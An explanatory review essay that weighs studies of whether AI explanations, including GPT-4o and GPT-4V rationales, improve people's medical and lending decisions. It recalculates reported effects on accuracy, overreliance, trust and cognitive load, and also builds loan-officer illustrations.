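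If people judge whether an answer is true by how rich its explanation is, an LLM may make that cue uninformative by producing a detailed, well-organised paragraph for any answer. Human advisers can do this too. Graeber and colleagues warn that the link between richness and truth may weaken or reverse when speakers want to persuade, so advice from a broker on commission might be no safer than advice from a chatbot.

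### Medical students and GPT-4o

The preprint *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM explanations on 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. For each question, they divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Half of the students saw only the recommendation, while the other half also saw a written explanation. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the students on an earlier set of questions.

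"Accuracy" here means the share of points on the right drug, not the share of right prescriptions. When the advice was right, explanations raised it from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When the advice was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Weighting each effect by how often it occurred gives the net gain:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

If both effects stayed fixed, explanations would break even at the AI accuracy p where the gains equal the losses:

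p × 6.3 = (1 − p) × 4.9

p = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) = 0.44

So explanations would help, on average, if the AI was right on more than about 44% of questions. But their effects are unlikely to stay fixed, because they depend on what the person already thinks, as the students' results show. Where students had first favoured the right drug, explanations added 0.6 points when the AI was right and took away 14.4 when it was wrong. In those cases, the AI would have to be right more than about 96% of the time (14.4 / 15.0) for explanations to help. Where students had first favoured a wrong drug, it would have to be right more than about 9% of the time.

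The next table compares these results with two other experiments. The first two rows cover only people who at first disagreed with the advice, while the third covers all decisions. The second row shows average points on the right drug, and the other rows show shares of decisions. Higher figures are better in every row.

| Study | Who explained | Right advice, without and with explanation | Wrong advice resisted, without and with explanation |
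|---|---|---|---|
| Graeber and colleagues | Other participants, by voice | 42.8%, 55.8% | 76.9%, 77.1% |
| Khanna and colleagues | GPT-4o, in writing | 74.6%, 88.4% | 35.7%, 21.3% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | An AI, in writing | 69.9%, 74.6% | 40.0%, 37.7% |

The first two rows fit the idea that human explanations carry a signal that AI explanations lack. The third row complicates this idea, because an AI's explanations also helped significantly when the advice was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against reading this result as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The same warning applies to some degree to comparing the first two rows, since the experiments used different subjects, tasks and measures.

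Khanna and colleagues explain their result by assuming that GPT-4o's explanations were equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. They also inferred how accurate students thought the AI was from how many points students moved to the drug it recommended. A student who starts with 20 points on each drug and then puts 90 on the recommended one is acting as if the AI were right 90% of the time. Students who saw explanations treated the AI as 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues emphasise how far these figures exceed the AI's true accuracy of 73%. However, the figures were already 84% and 76% without explanations, so explanations added only three or four points, and most of the overconfidence was present without them.

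Showing the AI's uncertainty did not reliably prevent the harm from explaining wrong advice. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Explaining wrong advice lowered performance by 3.1 points among students who saw a single recommendation and by 6.6 among those who saw probabilities. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made the harm worse, but the difference between the two drops is only about as large as its standard error. With or without explanations, students who saw probabilities did better when the advice was wrong than those who saw a single recommendation.

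The estimates of economic value deserve less weight. Khanna and colleagues value universal explanations at $1.82 billion a year worldwide, assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses and $11,000 per error. With a gain of 3.3 percentage points, those inputs multiply to about $181.5 billion, roughly 100 times their figure. Even the corrected figure treats students' gains on exam questions as errors avoided in real patients.

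Most importantly for a comparison with experts, no student received advice from a human. A consultant who confidently explained the wrong prescription might have misled them as badly as the AI did.

### What a direct test would need

In a direct test, experienced underwriters and an LLM would assess the same past loans, with outcomes known to the bank, and write down their reasons. The researchers would choose cases so that both sources were right equally often and wrong often enough to measure. Each loan officer would decide alone, see advice from one source, and decide again. Some officers would see the recommendation with its reasons, and others only the recommendation. The researchers would also swap the human and AI labels on the advice for some officers, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of its supposed author.

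The relevant measure is how much the reasons change the gap between the share of right advice and the share of wrong advice that officers adopt. Suppose officers who see no reasons adopt 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. If the underwriters' reasons raise the first figure to 70% and leave the second at 40%, those reasons have improved calibration. If the LLM's reasons raise both figures by ten percentage points, they have only made officers more compliant.

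No published study appears to combine all of this. Gaube's first experiment included wrong advice under both labels, but it did not vary the explanation, and humans wrote every text. Even the full test would leave out follow-up questions. Doctors and loan officers ask a colleague how sure she is and what would change her mind, and people can now ask a chatbot the same questions. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), such conversations could improve calibration by revealing more about the adviser's competence, or worsen it through rhetoric and appeals to authority.

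## Do explanations help experts and novices alike?

People may need knowledge of the field to judge an explanation, just as a doctor needs it to know what to ask a colleague or a chatbot. Suppose software recommends refusing a loan because the applicant's debts are high. A trainee can confirm that the debt figure is correct. An officer with twenty years' experience may also know that many applicants with similar debts repay their loans, so she can see that the reason is true but weak. If people use explanations this way, experts should benefit from them and novices should often be misled.

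In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with lay people and physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics.

### Two experiments with photographs of skin

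In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided which showed harmless moles and which showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a much harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with no short list to choose from. The AI was right on about 79% of the cases. The researchers also gave this task to 320 medical students to compare people with different amounts of training on the same cases.

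Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence score. Others saw the prediction with a heat map, with three similar images that carried the same diagnosis, or with a written rationale. GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images, wrote the rationales, but a different model made the diagnoses. The researchers sent GPT-4V each photograph with that model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. The rationales could therefore sound plausible, but GPT-4V had no access to how the other model had reached its prediction.

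### What lay people did with a written rationale

Lay people got 69.7% of the photographs right without AI and 75.8% right with it. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when people answered with AI instead of alone. For physicians, it counts only the first diagnosis on their list.

| Shown with the prediction | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all cases | Physicians, all cases |
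|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

The gain of 13.4 points and the loss of 21.1 include the effect of the prediction itself. Compared with a prediction and a confidence score, the rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own. But the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice widened by 34.5 points with rationales and by 23.2 points without them, and that difference is significant (p = 0.03). The evidence that rationales made lay people follow the AI more is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of either effect. Still, the difference between the gaps was the only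 significant result among three such comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

Because the AI was right on ten photographs in twelve, following it more often paid off on average:

10/12 × 4.8 − 2/12 × 6.5 = 4.0 − 1.1 = 2.9 points

If these two effects stayed the same, the rationales would be harmful on average with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time (6.5 / 11.3). The average also gives all errors equal weight. AI support reduced false alarms, raising accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points. It did little to help people find melanomas, where accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, a change that could easily be due to chance.

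Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, lay people gained 9 to 12 points more from poor rationales than from poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images, so the quality of the text seems to have mattered little to them. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the rationale cited the mole's mismatched halves. Anyone could see this in the photograph, but a person without training would not know that a benign mole can look like that too.

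### Did the physicians resist bad advice?

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points, whichever explanation they saw. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that experts can evaluate an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. In Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu adds that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

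The problem with this account is that the diagnosis the physicians had in mind was usually wrong. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy by more than 11.5 points. Lay people lost about 30% of their initial accuracy (21.1 / 69.7). The same proportional loss would have lowered the physicians' accuracy by about 3.5 points, and the study could easily have missed a drop that small because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. Physicians could also have followed bad advice without losing accuracy, by replacing their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI.

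Comparing physicians with medical students is fairer, since both groups judged the same kinds of cases. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was also right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

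But the label also catches people who ignore the AI and simply don't know the answer. Take a physician who has an 11.5% chance of being right on each of the two cases where the AI is wrong. The chance that she misses both is

0.885 × 0.885 = 0.78

so she would probably count as deferential even if she never looked at the AI's advice. The lower share among physicians may therefore mean only that they know more dermatology than students do, and it is weak evidence that they read the AI's reasons more critically. The same problem affects the finding, which Zewe also reports, that the most deferential people did worst without AI. People who know less are more likely to get the label in the first place.

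The preprint's supplement shows no steady increase in physicians' resilience with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI writes that resilience "scaled directly" with it. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but those with more than 20 years did not differ measurably. Scores on a short reasoning test were a clearer predictor, with higher scorers less often deferential.

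The results on confidence support Xu's account better. Among physicians who saw rationales, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.08 among physicians without AI. Among lay people, rationales made confidence a poorer match for accuracy when the AI was wrong. One would expect this if physicians used the reasons to judge how much to doubt an answer and lay people used them as grounds for believing it. However, the groups of physicians were small, and physicians who know when to doubt an answer may still not find a better one.

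The rationales didn't clearly help the physicians reach the right diagnosis, either. Physicians gained 8.1 points less from a prediction with a rationale than from one with only a confidence score, but this difference could be due to chance. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but the study doesn't establish that the prediction alone works best.

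### Physicians who saw the AI's answer first

The results so far are from the half of participants who answered alone before seeing the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues showed the other half the advice from the start, had them answer, then hid it and had them answer again. Final accuracy was nearly the same in both halves, for lay people and for physicians.

Among physicians who saw rationales, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher when the AI came first. This may be a weak point in the protection that expertise gives, as Columbia DBMI describes it, but the difference amounts to three or four people, because the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions with about 19 in each. The supplement reports no significant difference between the two orders. Among lay people, the share rose by 8.4 points on average, which was also not significant.

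### Ten clinicians with the same explanations

Averages for "physicians" or "lay people" can also hide large differences within a group. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate foetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each clinician judged 65 images in each of three stages, held at least a day apart.

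| Stage | What the clinician had | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The image | 23.5 days |
| 2 | The image and the AI's estimate | 15.7 days |
| 3 | The image, the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days |

The explanation showed parts of earlier images that resembled parts of the new one, so clinicians could see why the AI estimated that a foetus was, say, 30 weeks old. The AI's estimate clearly reduced the clinicians' error. With the explanation, the error fell by a further 1.4 days, but this drop was not statistically significant and may partly reflect practice, since everyone went through the stages in the same order.

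From the second stage to the third, the ten clinicians' average errors changed by the following numbers of days:

−7.1, −7.1, −5.9, −2.8, −1.1, −0.2, +0.4, +1.2, +4.4, +4.6

Six clinicians improved and four got worse. Changes of a day or less may be noise, but a change of seven days is half the average error in the final stage.

Part of the variation came from how closely clinicians followed the AI. One clinician's estimates fell within the AI's suggested range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards, and that clinician's error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement with the AI dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This second clinician reported that the explanations made them lose interest in the algorithm's output. The AI's average error was only 9.4 days, so clinicians who followed it more closely would usually improve, whether or not they understood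 the explanations.

That doesn't explain every case. A third clinician also improved by 7.1 days, although agreement with the AI rose only from 29% to 37%. The clinician said the AI had shown where to look, though it was sometimes completely off. This clinician may have learned something about reading the images from the explanations, which would be a better result than closer agreement.

Nicolson and colleagues found no trait that predicted which clinicians would improve with explanations, including age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful afterwards tended to have improved more, but a hospital couldn't use those ratings to decide in advance who should get explanations. With ten participants, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor, so experience may still matter.

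It is also unclear who counts as an expert in this experiment. Sonographers normally work out a foetus's age by measuring structures such as the head and comparing the results with a growth chart. Here they had to judge age by eye, which they had not been trained to do. They knew a great deal about foetal ultrasound but had no established way to check the AI's explanations.

Specialists may also gain little from explanations when the task is more familiar to them. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

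### A model biased on purpose

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

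Some of the predictions came from a model with a systematic bias. Explanations have the best chance of helping with such a model because its errors follow a pattern. Accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI with the standard model and explanations, but 11.3 points lower with the biased model's predictions. Explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

These clinicians were diagnosing common causes of a hospital emergency, a much more familiar task than diagnosing rashes from photographs was for Xu's physicians. They still got some diagnoses wrong that they would otherwise have got right. This makes clinical training in general a less likely explanation for the steady accuracy of Xu's physicians. But the explanations in this experiment predate current LLM rationales, and each clinician saw only a few cases, which left little time to discover a bias.

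### What explanations do to clinicians' trust

Most studies of clinicians have measured their trust in AI without checking whether it was deserved. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found ten that tested how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Five reported more trust, three found no effect, and in two the result varied with factors such as the form of the explanation.

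The count gives little reason to expect a dependable increase. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. One had two physicians, another didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part, and the largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan about their own attitudes. Some specialists seem to welcome explanations. Dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) trusted a system with explanations more than one without, and felt more confident in their diagnoses. A later eye-tracking study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, reports better accuracy as well.

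Two studies in the review, both by Naiseh and colleagues, suggest that experts do not always read explanations critically. In the first, which began with interviews of 16 physicians and pharmacists who worked in cancer care, some skipped the explanations and others looked to them to confirm what they already thought. In the second, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones. An expert who reads explanations for confirmation will catch the AI's error when it contradicts her own judgement, but may miss it when she has made the same mistake.

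The review also reports that in Gaube and colleagues' second experiment, in which all the advice was right, the arrows on the X-rays significantly improved diagnosis among physicians without specialist training in radiology, but not among radiologists.

### Expertise, confidence or difficulty?

Khanna and colleagues' study of medical students is the clearest counterexample to the idea that knowledge protects people from wrong advice. Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students who had first favoured the right drug. These students moved away from it when GPT-4o's explanations supported another.

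This need not contradict Xu's account, because preferring the right answer takes less knowledge than refuting a good argument for a wrong one. A student may remember that a drug is the usual treatment without knowing why the alternative would be dangerous for this patient. If the AI gives a detailed reason for the alternative, she can't rebut it. An experienced doctor might be able to, but Khanna and colleagues tested only students.

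Confidence may matter as much as knowledge. A student who put 40 of the 100 points on the right drug was presumably easier to sway than one who put 95 on it. But a person who is confident and wrong also resists good advice, so confidence would help people tell good advice from bad only if they were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones.

On a hard task, people get few answers right on their own, as Xu's physicians did, so there are few correct answers that wrong AI advice could change. They also know less that would help them check the AI's explanation. Xu's lay people and physicians worked on tasks of very different difficulty, so the study can't show how much of the difference between them came from expertise.

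Researchers could separate these causes by giving experts and novices the same cases and recording each person's answer and confidence before any advice. They could then compare only people who had started with the right answer and were equally sure of it. If explanations of wrong advice swayed the novices but not the experts, their difference in knowledge would be the likely reason. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

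A bank currently has little basis for assuming that explanations are safe for its senior loan officers and risky only for trainees. Senior officers may well be better at spotting a weak reason, but they are also more often right before they see a recommendation, so a persuasive rationale for a wrong one can turn more of their correct judgments into errors.

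## Do explanations reduce cognitive load?

An explanation could be useful even if it never changed a loan officer's decision, because it might make the decision less tiring. Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands relative to a person's limited working memory, which holds the few things they can think about at once. An officer weighing an applicant's income, debts and missed payments may have little working memory left for anything else. An explanation that points to the figure that matters saves her some effort, but reading it also takes effort.

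### Where the load comes from

Educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why some teaching materials make learning harder than it needs to be. The theory distinguishes three sources of load.

- Intrinsic load comes from the task itself, and grows with the number of things a person must consider together. Whether an applicant can afford a loan depends on income, debts and household size all at once, so the officer can't settle them one by one.
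- Extraneous load comes from poor presentation. If the debts are on one screen and the income on another, she has to carry figures in her head.
- Germane load is the effort of learning, for example working out that the model tends to misjudge people who have just become self-employed.

An explanation can lower one kind of load and raise another. A highlighted entry may spare the officer a search through the file, while a column of eleven signed numbers gives her more to read and reconcile. A bank that aimed only to minimize load would also discourage officers from working to learn when to doubt the model.

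### Why help can make a person work harder

In *Human and Machine* (2024), published in the journal *Management Science*, Tamer Boyacı, Caner Canyakmaz and Francis de Véricourt model a decision-maker with limited attention. Their subject is information from a machine in general, but the model also helps to show when an explanation would save effort. It works like this:

1. The officer starts with a belief about the application, such as a 20% chance that the loan would be good.
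2. She can examine the file as closely as she likes, but attention is costly, and more so when she is busy.
3. She stops when being surer would no longer be worth the effort.
4. If she has a machine, it first gives her accurate information about part of the case, at no mental cost. She updates her belief and then decides how much further to look.

Effort in such models is the amount of uncertainty she removes by her own examination:

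effort = H(belief before she looks) − H(belief when she stops)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H measures the decision-maker's uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when the chances are even, 0.72 when she is 80% sure, 0.29 when she is 95% sure, and 0 when she is certain.

In an invented example, a loan is good only if the applicant's finances are sound and his job will last. Of the applicants, 40% have sound finances and half have lasting jobs, independently of each other, so 20% of the loans would be good. The software can check the finances, but only the loan officer can judge the job. Approving a bad loan costs as much as rejecting a good one. A hurried officer stops looking once she is 75% sure that the loan is good or that it is bad, while an unhurried one continues until she is 95% sure.

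Without the software, the hurried officer refuses every applicant and reads no files, because she is 80% sure that any given loan would be bad. The software lets her refuse only the 60 applicants in 100 whose finances fail the check. Each of the other 40 loans has a 50% chance of being good, so she has a reason to read those files.

| | Hurried, alone | Hurried, with software | Unhurried, alone | Unhurried, with software |
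|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per application, in bits | 0 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Right decisions per 100 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 98 |
| Bad loans approved per 100 | 0 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The software reduces the unhurried officer's effort by about a third but increases the hurried officer's effort. This matches the general results in *Human and Machine*, where machine input always improves overall accuracy but can make one kind of error more common and can increase effort when the decision-maker's attention is most limited.

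On this view, an explanation lowers effort if it settles something the officer would otherwise have investigated. It raises effort if it makes the officer question a decision that had seemed settled, for example by showing that the model has no information about the applicant's new job, and the extra effort would then be a good sign.

In the model, the information is accurate and takes no effort to absorb, but neither is true of most explanations. The unhurried officer saves 0.15 bits per application, so if reading the explanation took more effort than that, she would be better off without it. A persuasive but wrong explanation could also save her effort by making her stop too early.

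### What each measure misses

Nobody can observe mental effort directly, so researchers rely on ratings or on physical and behavioural signs.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from 1988 | Ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration | People rate from memory, and an average over the six scales can hide changes in opposite directions. |
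| Single rating | One answer, such as how hard the task was from 1 to 7 | It can't separate a hard case from a confusing explanation. |
| Secondary task | How quickly a person does something else at the same time, such as pressing a key at a tone | The extra task may disturb the decision. |
| Pupil size | How far the pupils widen, as they do with mental effort | Pupils also react to emotion and light, so a bright heat map can affect them. |
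| Eye fixations | How often and how long the gaze rests on one spot | A fuller screen attracts more fixations, and they don't show why a person looked. |

Low effort ratings are especially hard to interpret. Suppose two officers rate their effort at 2 out of 7. One read the explanation, went straight to the debt figure it cited and saw that the recommendation was sound. The other clicked "accept" without reading anything. Their pupils would probably be similar in size too. To tell the officers apart, a researcher would have to include some wrong recommendations and see who noticed.

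### Compared with what?

A claim that explanations reduce load also depends on the alternative. Suppose officers rate their effort at 6 out of 7 without AI, 3 with the AI's recommendation alone, 4 with the recommendation and a list of attributions, and 5 with the recommendation and a counterfactual. Three statements about the attributions are then true:

- Explained AI against no AI: effort falls by 2 points.
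- Explained AI against AI-only support: effort rises by 1 point.
- One kind of explanation against another: attributions take 1 point less effort than counterfactuals.

As in Haag's results on accuracy, the comparison with no AI includes the effect of the recommendation itself. Here, the recommendation produced all of the benefit, and the explanation reversed some of it. A bank that already has a model needs the comparison with AI-only support to decide whether to add an explanation. Once it has decided to add one, the comparison between kinds of explanation becomes useful.

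### Which kind of explanation feels easiest?

Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, compared five kinds of explanation in one experiment. He recruited 271 medical students online and analysed the answers of 246. Each student judged whether six chest X-rays showed COVID-19, one with each kind of explanation and one with none, and rated their mental effort from 1 to 7 after each one.

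| What the students saw | Median effort | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the model works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| A counterfactual | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar images | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why the model did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| The area that mattered to the model | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

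Students reported much less effort when the explanation marked the relevant part of the X-ray than when it described the model as a whole, and they were right far more often. However, each kind of explanation came with only two X-rays, and each student saw one of them. A physician checked that the tasks were equally difficult, but some of the differences may still come from the images.

The top row is harder to interpret because Herm doesn't make clear whether students without an explanation saw the AI's prediction. They probably didn't, since their 49% accuracy is about what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question, and the model was right on 96% of the images used to validate it. If they didn't see it, the drop from 6 to 2 compares explained AI with no AI, and we don't know how far effort would have fallen if students had seen the prediction alone.

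The experiment also can't show whether low effort meant better understanding. Herm did not measure reliance, but he suspects that the simplest explanations encouraged overreliance. He expected the students who called their effort "extremely low" to be the most accurate, but they weren't. He suggests that there may have been too few of them, or that people grow careless when a task requires little effort, a state psychologists call cognitive underload.

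Across all the answers, Herm reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and accuracy. That figure seems to come from seven averages, one for each point on the effort scale, so it leaves out most of the variation between students. He also combines effort, accuracy and time into a single score for "mental efficiency", which ranges from 0.34 for the marked area to −0.34 for no explanation. A student who quickly copied a good model's answer would also score well.

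### Easier loan decisions, harder explanations

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group worked without AI. A second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy in tests. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: similar examples, SHAP attributions, a rule or counterfactuals. After each application, participants rated the task from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult).

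The AI's confidence had the clearest influence on these ratings. Participants rated applications about 0.41 points easier when it was high. An earlier version of the paper by Cau and Spano gives the results for each application, and two of them show why an easy decision isn't necessarily good.

| | AI right, high confidence | AI wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty | 3.3 | 3.3 |
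| Participants who decided correctly | 85.4% | 14.6% |

Participants rated the two decisions equally easy, and 85.4% agreed with the AI on each. The AI was right about one and wrong about the other, so most participants also got one right and one wrong. A bank that looked only at the difficulty ratings would not have noticed the errors.

Explanations had a less certain effect. Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals reduced cognitive load when the AI was right, citing a coefficient of −0.48. But this is evidence only that counterfactuals changed the ratings more favourably when the AI was right than when it was wrong, relative to a comparison group that probably had no AI. The coefficient would also be −0.48 if counterfactuals made no difference with right advice and made decisions 0.48 points harder with wrong advice, so it doesn't establish that they reduced cognitive load when the AI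 was right.

Cau and Spano had not planned this test in advance, but its p-value of 0.0009 is low enough to survive a correction for about 50 comparisons, so chance is not a very good explanation for the result. If the pattern holds up, explanations that make right advice feel easy and wrong advice feel hard could help people by warning them about wrong advice, though only if they act on the warning.

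Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions. This is consistent with the other rating, which was about the loan decision rather than the explanation. A person may struggle with three altered versions of an application and then feel that the decision is obvious. Layout alone can't explain the counterfactuals' effect, because the similar examples looked almost the same on screen and had no measurable effect.

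Counterfactuals also made participants follow correct predictions more often. Participants may have found the decision easier because they understood why the AI was right, or agreeing with it may simply have felt easy; the ratings are consistent with both explanations.

Cau and Spano expected people who enjoy demanding mental work to find the explained decisions easier than other people would. The difference was only 0.08 points, which could easily be due to chance.

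The experiment had a group without AI and a group with AI-only support, so it could have addressed all three comparisons. But Cau and Spano report no direct test of whether people with explanations found the decisions easier than people who saw only the AI's information. Their most reliable result on load is the effect of high confidence, and the AI-only group saw the confidence information too.

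### What the eyes of 76 dermatologists showed

Chanda and colleagues compared AI support with and without explanations. In their eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They first judged the images with only the AI's diagnosis, then again with an explanation that named the features typical of melanoma or of a harmless mole and showed where they were.

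Average accuracy on the two kinds of image was 79.9% with the diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations. Each image was worth 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain was a little less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

Because the explanations always came second, some of this gain may come from the dermatologists having seen the images before. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have already seen. But even dermatologists who don't recognise a mole may still benefit from having practised on 16 images.

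Explanations did not reduce the number of fixations, the researchers' measure of load.

| Average fixations per image | Diagnosis alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Fixations lasted 0.31 seconds on average, so the explanations added between 0.8 and 1 second of looking. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not reduce cognitive load, but perhaps redirected it towards understanding the reasons. The fixation counts fit this conclusion, but the dermatologists may simply have looked more because the screen had more on it. Fixation counts also don't measure mental effort directly, since a person can glance at a label without thinking hard, or think hard about a mole while staring at one spot.

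If fixations are a good measure of load, they should clearly increase with the difficulty of the image. Chanda and colleagues judged difficulty by how much the dermatologists disagreed with one another. When they analysed the two kinds of eye-tracker separately, they found correlations between difficulty and fixations of 0.11 to 0.24, which means difficulty accounts for at most about 6% of the variation. The equipment made a much bigger difference. When dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis and agreed with it, webcams recorded 8.2 fixations per image and dedicated eye-trackers recorded 19.4, though with different participants.

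The effect of disagreement is more convincing because it appeared with both kinds of equipment and with and without explanations. Dermatologists looked about 36% to 38% more when their diagnosis differed from the AI's. Disagreement may have made them look again, or they may have disagreed most often about images that were hard anyway.

### More detail, little change in mental demand

Clinicians' ratings of cognitive load show much the same pattern. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians began without AI and then completed four stages of ten images each, with more information at every stage. After each stage, they rated their mental demand and stress on a five-point scale, using two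 questions from the NASA-TLX.

The table shows how far the ratings moved from those for the AI's classification alone.

| What the clinicians saw | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Classification and probabilities | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| The same, with the suspected tumour marked | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked | −0.11 | +0.21 |

None of the changes in mental demand was statistically significant. The largest was equivalent to five of the 28 clinicians lowering their rating by one point. Estimated mental demand with the most detailed explanations was only 0.07 points higher than at the previous stage and still lower than with the classification alone, although Rezaeian and colleagues write that these explanations increased mental demand.

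Stress rose significantly when the software marked the suspected tumour (p = 0.015), by the equivalent of 11 clinicians each moving up one point. This was one of six comparisons, and the rise would no longer be significant after a standard correction for that number. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness may have added to the stress and practice may have lowered the mental demand. Tiredness can't be the whole reason, because stress was lower in the final stage.

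A rise in stress wouldn't necessarily count against the marks. A clinician who sees an outline around a possible cancer she had missed has good reason to feel uneasy, and may look at the image more carefully. Averaging the whole NASA-TLX could have hidden these changes, since mental demand and stress moved in opposite directions.

Rezaeian and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that found no significant difference in cognitive load between AI support with explanations and AI support without them. Together with the fixation counts, this result makes it doubtful that adding an explanation to a recommendation reduces effort much. But a small reduction could easily have gone undetected with only 28 clinicians and a five-point scale.

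The participants in these experiments also had no other work to do during the task. In the *Management Science* model, whether added information raises or lowers a person's effort can depend on how busy she is, so a radiologist with forty scans waiting may respond differently than she did in a study. Even if she reports less effort with explanations, the hospital would need to check whether she still notices the AI's mistakes.

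## Do explanations speed up decisions?

Explanations may help a loan officer decide faster even if she finds the decisions no easier. But an explanation takes time to read, so it saves time overall only if it shortens or replaces something else she does.

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the officer takes 10 seconds to read an application and the model's recommendation. In 40% of cases, she spends another 30 seconds checking the recommendation against the file. Her average time per application is

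10 + 0.40 × 30 = 22 seconds

The bank then adds an explanation that takes 6 seconds to read. If she reads it every time and checks a share x of the cases, she breaks even when

10 + 6 + x × 30 = 22

x = 0.20

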